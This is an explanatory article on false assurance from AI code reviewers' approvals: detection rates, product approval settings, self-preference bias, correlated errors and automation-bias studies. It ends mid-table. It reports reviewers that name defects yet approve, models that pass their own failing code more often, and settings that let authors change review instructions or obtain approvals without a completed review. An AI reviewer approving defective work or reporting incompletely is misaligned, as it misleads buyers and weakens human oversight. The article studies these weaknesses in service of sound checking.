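# False assurance when buyers accept work because an AI reviewer approved it

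## What is false assurance from an AI reviewer?

False assurance means having more confidence in a piece of work than the check on it justifies. An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines finished work, such as software, a contract or a report, and either reports defects or approves it. It may approve the work by saying that it passes or just by reporting no defects. Because of the approval, a buyer may inspect the work less closely and accept a defect that the reviewer missed but a closer look might have caught.

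The definition compares how sure the approval makes the buyer with how sure the buyer has reason to be, so assurance can be false even when the work is good. In an invented example, a company buys 100 software changes a month from a contractor, and 30 of them contain a defect serious enough that the company would refuse the change if it knew. The company knows roughly how many changes are defective, but not which ones. The contractor then starts sending every change through an AI reviewer that approves everything, perhaps because someone configured it wrongly. The reviewer is right about 70 of the 100 changes, but because sound and defective changes get the same approval, the company has learnt nothing about any of them. If it relaxes its inspection because of the approvals, it has no grounds for doing so on any of the 100 changes, including the 70 sound ones.

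A buyer whose confidence is about right can still receive a bad change, and this is not false assurance. A company that knows its reviewer misses some defects, and keeps inspecting approved changes with that in mind, will still occasionally accept an undetected defect, meaning one that remains in the work after every check before acceptance.

A reviewer's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of real defects it finds, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound items it wrongly flags. The reviewer that approves everything has a detection rate of zero, even though its false alarm rate is perfect. How much an approval should raise the company's confidence depends on both rates and on how many of the 100 changes were defective.

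An approval can also mislead by covering less than the buyer supposes. Code Review, a service in which Claude models from the AI company Anthropic inspect software changes, checks by default for bugs that would break the product in use, but not for formatting preferences or missing test coverage. A clean result therefore gives the buyer no reason to think that the contractor tested the change properly, though a manager who sees it may well think so.

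### From delivery to acceptance

Software teams usually submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits to a code base that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges them into the product. In the example, one of the contractor's developers writes the change, perhaps with an AI coding tool, and opens a pull request. The contractor reviews it and hands it over. The company inspects it, may run its own tests, and decides whether to accept it. Acceptance means that the buyer takes the work as meeting the contract, and it usually limits the buyer's later remedies. An AI approval can enter this sequence at the contractor or the company, either on its own or as the basis for a person's sign-off.

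When a supplier's AI reviewer approves work, the buyer receives little beyond the verdict. The buyer did not choose the tool, its settings or its instructions, and cannot tell from the approval what they were.

A buyer that uses its own AI reviewer knows what it ran and can test the tool on changes with known defects. The risk is that the tool's approval replaces human review. If an engineer who used to read every delivered change now reads only those the tool flags, no engineer reads the defective changes it misses before the buyer accepts them.

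A human approval that rests on an AI's work is harder to recognise, because the company sees only a person's name. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company with widespread access to AI tools. Of the 996 who described how they use AI in review, 79% used it to understand a change and guide their reading, which may well make them better reviewers. But 23% had an AI generate comments and post them automatically, unedited, and 13% posted unedited AI-generated comments by hand. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, one of whom said that lots of people just rubber-stamp changes. That developer was discussing the number and size of changes, so the remark is weak evidence about AI reviewers.

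The person who signs may not be independent of the author either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public projects on the code-hosting service GitHub, the developer who invoked the AI agent was the only person to examine the result. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The comparison reverses if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. This comparison concerns AI as a writer of code and does not show how an AI reviewer's approval affects the person who signs.

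### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. An engineer who opens an AI-approved change, sees no comments and signs off without reading the code is showing this bias. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it has seemed reliable. For example, an engineer might reread one approved change in ten, find no problems for several months and then stop rereading them.

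The two often occur together, and sound work encourages both. The company in the example receives 70 sound changes every month. Each one that works as promised seems to be evidence that the reviewer is reliable, even if the reviewer approves everything.

Researchers who study how people work with automation distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a flag that is wrong, for instance by changing code that worked. A wrong flag wastes time and can lead to a new defect, but an engineer can check the flagged line and reject the flag. When the reviewer misses a problem, the engineer has no specific line to check and has to search the whole change as though nobody had reviewed it, which is the work the approval seemed to save.

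GitHub warns in its *Application card* for Copilot agents that its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that do not exist. It tells users to consider each comment carefully before acting on it, in case the comment is wrong, and to supplement the tool with careful human review of the code to catch what it misses.

### What an approval means in current products

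Many software teams require a certain number of reviewers to approve a pull request before anyone may merge it. Whether an AI reviewer's approval counts towards that number depends on the product and its settings.

GitHub's earlier user instructions described every Copilot review as a comment, which could not count as a required approval. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a new option in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment does not count as a required approval. If an administrator turns on the new option, Copilot can also submit an approval that does count, just as a teammate's would. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new edits to the pull request cancel the approval. If a repository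 (a project's store of code) requires one approval and has no other rule requiring a person, Copilot with the option turned on can meet the requirement without any human reading the code.

CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, offers a comparable feature called Automatic Approvals, also off by default. Once a team turns it on, the tool requests changes when it finds a blocking problem and approves when the problems are resolved and its other conditions are met. Its approval counts towards the number of approvals required. *PR Routing & Approval*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes an agent that assigns human reviewers and can approve pull requests it classes as low-risk. Cursor cautions that the agent does not replace a full code review.

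Anthropic's Code Review posts findings as comments and never approves or blocks a pull request. Its entry in the list of automated checks always ends with the status "neutral", even when the review has failed or run out of time. If the service finds nothing, the entry shows that it detected no issues, and the service may also post a short comment confirming this. This is not a formal approval, but a person deciding whether to accept the change may treat it as one, so the definition of an approval has to include a review that finds nothing.

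The settings matter most to an outside buyer who receives a supplier's approval. A team using CodeRabbit can let only critical findings block approval, so an approved change may still have open findings one severity level below critical. If the team's filters exclude every file in a change, the tool can approve the change without reviewing its contents. Another option, off by default, lets the tool approve changes whose review it skipped, for example because they were too large. When Automatic Approvals is on, a pull request's author can by default post a command that makes CodeRabbit approve it without a completed review of the latest version. Teams can withdraw that permission. If they set a limit on the risk that the tool may approve, the latest version must have a completed review first.

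Whoever writes a change may also be able to rewrite the instructions for its review. Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenience for testing new instructions, and it probably is one in a team whose members trust each other. Cursor is stricter with its approval policies. If a pull request edits a policy, the agent does not use the edited text to relax the requirements for that pull request. A contractor's claim that an AI approved the work can therefore mean anything from a thorough review to no review, so the company has to ask what the review involved.

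Some organisations have warned their own staff not to rely too heavily on AI tools. A UK Ministry of Justice guide tells developers that Copilot does not replace human code review, security review or testing, and that every pull request must still go through the existing approval process.

### How common AI review is

LeadDev, a publishing and events company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a 2026 report on AI code review. The report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, has an obvious interest in the subject. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). Self-review is only one form of AI review, so the share of organisations that use any form may well be higher.

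AI review was close to universal at the single company that Newman and colleagues studied, where 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot through GitHub, and one technology company with generous access to AI is a poor guide to the rest. Both surveys cover organisations checking code in their own development process, so they don't show how often a buyer accepts a contractor's work because an AI reviewer approved it.

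Kerner reports that 82% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The depth of that review is less certain, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects against commission errors but doesn't help with changes the tool didn't flag, which are the ones that reach a buyer with a clean approval.

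Few of the organisations could easily find out how much their reviewers miss. Only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that escape into production, while 30% said that theirs track how much AI processing they consume, and 24% reported no code review metrics at all. LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In response, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

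## How much does an AI approval tell the buyer about the work?

An approval is evidence that a change is sound only if the reviewer approves a larger share of sound changes than of defective ones. Suppose the company from the earlier example still buys 100 software changes a month, 30 of them defective, but the contractor replaces the reviewer that approved everything with one that has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The new reviewer flags 18 of the 30 defective changes and approves the other 12. It wrongly flags 7 of the 70 sound changes and approves the other 63. The company receives 75 approved changes, of which 12 (16%) are defective, down from 30% with the old reviewer.

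The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let p be the share of changes that are defective, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of all changes, the reviewer approves a share p(1 − r) that is defective and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that is sound. The chance that an approved change is defective is the defective share divided by the sum of the two:

P(defect | approved) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

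In the example, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16.

Before the review, the odds that a change is defective are 30 to 70. An approval multiplies those odds by (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is the share of defective changes the reviewer flags and f is the share of sound changes it flags. Here the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, so the odds fall to 12 to 63. If r and f are equal, as when the reviewer approves everything or flags changes at random, the multiplier is 1 and the approval gives no evidence about whether the change is defective.

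The detection rate usually matters more than the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 30%, the risk on an approved change would rise from 16% to about 20%. If the detection rate instead fell from 60% to 30%, the risk would rise to 25%. The table shows this risk for several detection and defect rates, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | 10% of changes defective | 30% defective | 50% defective |
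|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 25% | 44% |
| 60% | 5% | 16% | 31% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The supplier's defect rate matters as much as the tool. If the AI reviewer catches 60% of defective changes, an approved change from a supplier that gets half its changes wrong is about three times as likely to be defective as an unreviewed change from a supplier that gets one in ten wrong.

The formula gives an average over all approved changes and assumes that each change went through review once. If the contractor resubmits a rejected change until the reviewer approves it, the approval is weaker evidence that the work is good.

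### Measured detection and false alarm rates

To use the formula, a buyer needs both rates for their reviewer, but most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure only how many known defects a reviewer finds. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both rates in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They took 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites in Python. All 90 had passed a public benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run code.

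Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, rejected 55% of the wrong patches at high effort and 33% at low effort. It rejected 6% of the correct patches at both settings. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and 6 of them were wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, rejected only 22% of the wrong patches at low effort.

These detection rates may be lower than a buyer would get on ordinary work, because Shen and colleagues selected wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests. Some of the misses may also be defensible. A language model later classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing the stricter test on behaviour that the original request did not require. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of those 32, but only 1 of the 6 patches that the classifier marked as clearly failing a requirement. Six patches are too few to establish a rate.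 Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software relies on this kind of AI review.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, also measured how often AI reviewers flag defective and correct work, using short Python programs by Claude Haiku 4.5. A program counted as defective if it passed the tests its author could see but failed hidden ones, so these defects too had survived an earlier check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 11% of the defective programs in a single reading. When it read each program eight times and a flag from any reading counted, it caught 30% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. Dong also pooled 20 readings from three groups of AI reviewers, which together caught 48% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones.

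The next table puts these rates into the formula for the example company, where 30% of changes are defective. The last column is a calculation, not a finding of either study.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Risk on an approved change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 30% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 55% | 6% | 17% |
| Opus 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | 33% | 6% | 23% |
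| Haiku 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | 22% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings (Dong) | 30% | 16% | 26% |
| Pooled reviewers, 20 readings (Dong) | 48% | 36% | 26% |

An approval after 20 readings is barely better evidence that a change is sound than an approval after 8. With 20 readings, the reviewer would approve about 16 of the 30 defective changes instead of 21, but it would also wrongly flag about 25 sound changes instead of 11. The share of defects among the approved changes therefore stays almost the same.

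AI reviewers did better on bugs from real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in public projects and traced each one to the pull request that contained it. They had AI agents review those pull requests without telling the agents that a bug existed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of tasks. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

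Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were found only afterwards. Opus 5 named 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers caught and 64.2% of the ones they missed. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a buyer, because hard-to-notice defects are the buyer's greatest risk. On 800 further tasks from two private repositories at one large company, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%.

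These results cannot be used directly in the formula. Every pull request in the set contained a bug, so the study does not measure a false alarm rate. It also counted a bug as found if the review mentioned it among the top five findings. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and not all of them would block an approval.

Older models and some commercial tools did much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 known defects, after using a language model to remove those that a reviewer could not infer from the code. The best agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A buyer who reads a few sensible comments from a tool may well conclude that it finds most defects, which would have been badly wrong here. On another benchmark,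 *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports detection rates between 5% and 29%. In the configurations that found the most, only 7% to 8% of the comments matched a known issue.

There is less evidence on how AI reviewers treat sound work. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a small test in which agents had to review and fix five pull requests that contained no errors. Working alone, they made unnecessary edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The instruction to fix the code probably encouraged these edits, so the figures are not false alarm rates for a reviewer that only gives a verdict.

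### Which defects AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers do best on bugs visible in the changed lines. In an analysis by Yang and colleagues, the odds of catching such a bug were about 2.6 times the odds of catching one that could be found only by knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The odds were also lower for large changes, for changes that mixed different kinds of file, and for changes meant to fix another bug. Approval of a large change is therefore weaker evidence that the work is free of bugs than the reviewer's average detection rate suggests.

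Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. In a few cases, the code author's explanation misled them. On a pull request from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. A contractor who honestly believes a change works will write the same kind of description.

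Omissions are also hard for AI reviewers to find. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functionality, even though it had the original request to compare the work with. Because the errors were planted and Song did not check the automated scoring by hand, the difference between the types of error is more informative than the exact percentages.

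A reviewer may also describe a defect and approve the work anyway. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times across all models and settings. In 111 of those reviews, the reviewer named the defect in its feedback, according to AI models that classified the text. The reviewer may have judged that the request did not cover the defect. A buyer who receives only the verdict does not see that feedback.

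### When similar models write and review the work

The detection rate in the formula has to be for the defects this particular author makes. A model that misunderstands a requirement while writing code may misunderstand it the same way while reviewing. Suppose the reviewer in the example finds 60% of defects in general but only 40% of those in code it wrote itself. It then approves 18 of the 30 defective changes, and the risk that an approved change is defective is 22% instead of 16%.

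Some models wrongly pass their own work more often than other models' work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs would pass individual tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio probably reflects how rarely it passed other models' failing code. Four of the 12 models showed no clear bias on this task.

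These ratios may measure more than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that studies can mistake real differences in quality for self-preference. For example, a strong model may fail only the hardest problems, which are also the ones any judge is most likely to get wrong. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they control for difficulty. The cause matters less to a buyer than to a researcher, because under either explanation the model misses more defects in its own work.

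Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern outside programming. They tested 37 open models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking improved the results most when the model checking the answer came from a different family than the model that wrote it, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models.

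Dong's results on code are harder to interpret. On scientific programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 72.8% of the defective ones and wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones. When Haiku reviewed its own programs, its detection rate was 46.9 percentage points lower and its false alarm rate was 18%. At those rates, the risk of a defect in an approved change at the example company would be 15% after a review by Terra and 28% after a review by Haiku. But the difference may arise because Terra is a better reviewer, rather than because Haiku was reviewing its own work. On the short Python programs, a stronger model from Haiku's vendor also caught fewer defects than Terra when Dong counted only blocking findings, but it caught more when Dong counted every finding.

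A reviewer from another company can make the work worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote each solution, then the same model or the other reviewed it without running it and returned it unchanged or revised. Claude's review raised the share of correct GPT-5.5 solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own solutions raised it to 84.5%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, while Claude's review of its own solutions left it unchanged. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence from the author.

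### Approvals from more than one model

A second approval reduces risk most when the two reviewers miss different defects. Suppose the example company accepts only changes that two reviewers approve, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both approve about 5 of the 30 defective changes and 57 of the 70 sound ones, so the risk that an accepted change is defective is 8%. If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, the risk stays at 16%.

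Song's experiment falls between these cases. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus 4.6. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 96. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer, not just a different one. Song could not check the records of the Opus reviews against the model's raw output, which makes the comparison less certain.

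Tests outside code review suggest that models from different companies share many errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
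- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than other pairs.

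*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on automated verifiers, cites an estimate that nine leading AI judges carry about as much weight as two independent votes. The estimate doesn't give buyers a figure for code or contracts, but it is a good reason not to treat three AI approvals as three independent checks.

### What the reviewer was asked and able to see

An approval covers only the requirements the reviewer was given. Suppose a company needs its invoicing software to apply a discount that it negotiated with its largest customer, but the contractor doesn't mention the discount in the pull request. An AI reviewer given only the code and the description may correctly find that they match, but the company would still refuse the change. The reviewer will miss nearly all defects like this, however capable the model is. If it misses all 15 such defects among the 30 defective changes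 and catches 60% of the other 15, it approves 21 defective changes and 63 sound ones. The chance that an approved change is defective is then 25% instead of 16%.

Gaps in the specification may explain many of the misses in Dong's experiment. Three groups of AI reviewers never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the specification did not settle what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. Dong added this analysis after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments, so the exact share is uncertain.

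Missing context may also explain part of the weaker performance on private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company repositories that Yang and colleagues used were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for a fifth of the fall in performance. A buyer's work is probably more like the private repositories, because whether the work is right often depends on the buyer's own systems and rules.

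An approval's value as evidence also depends on the reviewer's instructions. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. The reviewers could comment on security or performance but could not reject a patch for either, so an approval under these instructions is poor evidence that a patch is secure. In one of Dong's tests, the reviewer flagged 10 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, and 25 when its instructions included an extra sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. It may also have flagged more correct programs, but the sample was too small to be sure.

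The same limits apply when the buyer is paying for a report. Dong tested an automatic check that traces each number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the results file or the analysis log. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of the 25 results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log, but the automatic check flagged none of them. If a supplier says every figure has passed a source check, the buyer has good reason to believe the report matches its sources, but the sources may be wrong.

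## Do people find fewer defects once a machine has inspected?

In several experiments, people who inspected items that a machine had already checked found fewer of the defects it had missed than people who inspected the same items without a machine's help. Other experiments found no clear difference. The question matters to a buyer because the AI reviewer at the example company still approves 12 defective changes a month. The company's engineers are the last people who can catch them before acceptance, and they start their inspection knowing that the AI found nothing wrong.

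Researchers have mostly studied this outside software. Their participants inspected circuit boards, flew simulated aircraft, proofread a letter or read medical scans, often with a pretend machine whose mistakes the researchers had planned. The results show how people respond to an earlier check, but a buyer cannot use them to work out what share of defects an engineer will miss after an AI approves the work.

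### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people inspect less carefully after a robot has already checked the work. They analysed the results of 42 students, who each searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images contained 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks. The images were blurred, and students moved a square with the mouse to sharpen one small part at a time, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

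Some students worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking boards that a robot arm called Panda had inspected, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers asked them to look for defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks. The researchers had actually chosen the marks in advance, and the robot inspected nothing. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but left out five of the 24 in the last, so the robot seemed to have found 94.8% of all defects.

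Students who worked alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, missing about 15%, while students who worked after the robot found 3.30, missing about 34%.

Effort looked similar in both groups. On average, students uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of the image area, whether or not a robot had inspected the images first. Both groups spent about 19 seconds on each image at the start and about 11 by the end. Afterwards, they gave similar answers, saying they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task. A manager who only tracked time or asked people how carefully they had worked would not have noticed a problem.

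Cymek and colleagues think the students who inspected after the robot kept moving the square as before but paid less attention to what it revealed. They point to an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that showed an error and still did not notice it. In another study, most pilots looked at the display of their autopilot's mode but did not realise the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers did not measure attention. They suggest that future studies record brain activity.

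The measurements don't rule out other explanations. They are averages for whole boards, so a student could have spent extra seconds confirming the red marks, hurried over the rest and still had a normal total. The statistical comparisons of time and area also cover only the first three blocks, before the robot had missed anything, although search times in the last block were similar too. Practice may also have contributed, because by the last block students working alone had found dozens of defects themselves, while the others had seen only defects that were marked for them.

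The difference in detection is uncertain because it rests on five defects per person. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the robot had no effect. That value fits only a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers call for a larger study. They also suspect the effect may be stronger at work than in a laboratory, where people assume someone is watching them, but they have no field data to support this.

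### When the earlier inspector is a person

The students may have been less attentive because a machine had checked the boards, or because someone else had, whether human or machine. The second explanation would be a case of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. If social loafing explains the result, a human colleague's approval should have a similar effect.

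Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with human partners. Participants looked for a letter E hidden in the noise of 320 images that resembled mammograms. The images contained 36 targets, nine in each block of 80 images. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

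In one experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspectors could not see what their partners had marked. In the other, with 57, they saw marks that they thought came from their partners but that Cymek had scripted. These marks covered every target in the first three blocks and none in the last. The table shows how many of the nine targets in a block each group found.

| Inspector | Partner's marks hidden (average over all blocks) | Partner's marks visible (last block only) |
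|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First of two | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second of two | 4.10 | 3.05 |

Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between individual inspectors. However, with groups of about 20, the experiments could reliably detect only large effects, so second inspectors might still find moderately fewer defects.

Seeing the marks did change how the second inspectors worked. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, although only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. They also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 per session, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. Cymek suggests that they needed more evidence before marking anything. That would save time on false alarms, but it may also make an inspector hesitate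 to add a real defect to a colleague's findings.

Second inspectors found 5% fewer targets than people alone, while students who followed the robot found 22% fewer defects. The two studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that people relax after a machine but not after a person. The letters were much harder to find than the circuit-board defects, and Cymek put participants under time pressure. The scripted partner also stopped marking anything in the last block, which is easier to notice than five missing marks among 19 correct ones.

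Other studies that Cymek reviews suggest that a machine is not necessary for the effect:

- Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check documents for errors. Those who checked after a highly reliable person spent less time and missed more errors than people working alone, but those who checked after a less reliable person did not.
- Cymek and Manzey (2022) had participants check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked far less and found fewer faults. When they could not see the ratings, their checking did not fall.
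- Bertović (2016) told some second inspectors that the person before them was highly experienced. It made no difference to how many flaws they found in images of a copper component, probably because they could see that this person had found only 66% of the flaws.

An experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), which Cymek and colleagues describe, also found no clear difference between working with a human and working with a robot. People packed cotton balls into gift bags alone and then with a human or a robot. They packed about as many bags and made about as many mistakes in every condition, though those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort. The task did not involve inspection, so a fair test would show two groups the same marked defects and tell one group that a machine had marked them and the other that a person had.

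### Watching a machine while doing other work

Workload may explain some of the mixed results. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people took part in a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the system missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

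After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant detection rate were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system had a changing rate. This happened even though some of the constant rates were low, so predictability may matter as much as a good record. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the detection rate varied.

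The effect did not appear when people had nothing else to do, which fits Cymek's 2024 results. But the circuit-board students missed more defects even though inspection was their only task, so workload seems to make the problem worse but isn't necessary for it. An engineer who reviews a contractor's changes between other jobs is probably more like the participants who had to fly the plane.

A later simulation compared people with and without a machine on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment, which she published with two colleagues in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but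 that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the published miss rates as 41% and 3%. Skitka's report to NASA also says that students with the aid responded correctly to 65% of the six events, but its average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, which matches the published 41% miss rate.

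The students with the aid estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Although they underestimated the aid, they missed far more of the unannounced events than the other group. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

Students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions than when it gave none. The gauges or map contradicted six of the aid's instructions, and students followed 3.92 of these on average. But an AI approval mainly creates a risk of omission errors, so the 41% figure is more relevant to a buyer, although it doesn't carry over directly to code review.

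Skitka then tried several ways to reduce both kinds of error among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. In a pair, the second person helped watch for events while also doing multiplication problems. Skitka told some students that they had to verify every instruction, and taught others what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid.

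None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The explanation did reduce commission errors, where a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check. These averaged 2.59 out of six after the explanation, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

Adding people can also reduce each person's effort. Cymek describes an earlier experiment of hers in which people checked the decisions of an automatic system at a simulated chemical plant. People working in pairs each checked so much less that a pair did not cover a significantly larger share of the decisions than one person working alone.

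### Proofreading with a spell-checker

Like AI reviewers, spelling and grammar checkers mark suspected errors in finished text and leave the rest unmarked. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, asked 33 students to proofread a one-page business letter. About half used Microsoft Word with its red and green underlining, and the others worked without it. According to Government Technology, students with high scores on a verbal aptitude test averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17.

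The stronger students lost most of their advantage when they used the software. They may have lost more because they had been good at finding errors on their own and then stopped looking. But the 33 students were split by both software use and test score, so each average comes from only about eight people. The reported totals also combine overlooking errors that the software left unmarked with changing correct text because the software had wrongly marked it, so they are weak evidence on omission errors alone.

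### Radiologists shown wrong AI results

Students may be easier to mislead than professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for rating mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

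| Radiologist's experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
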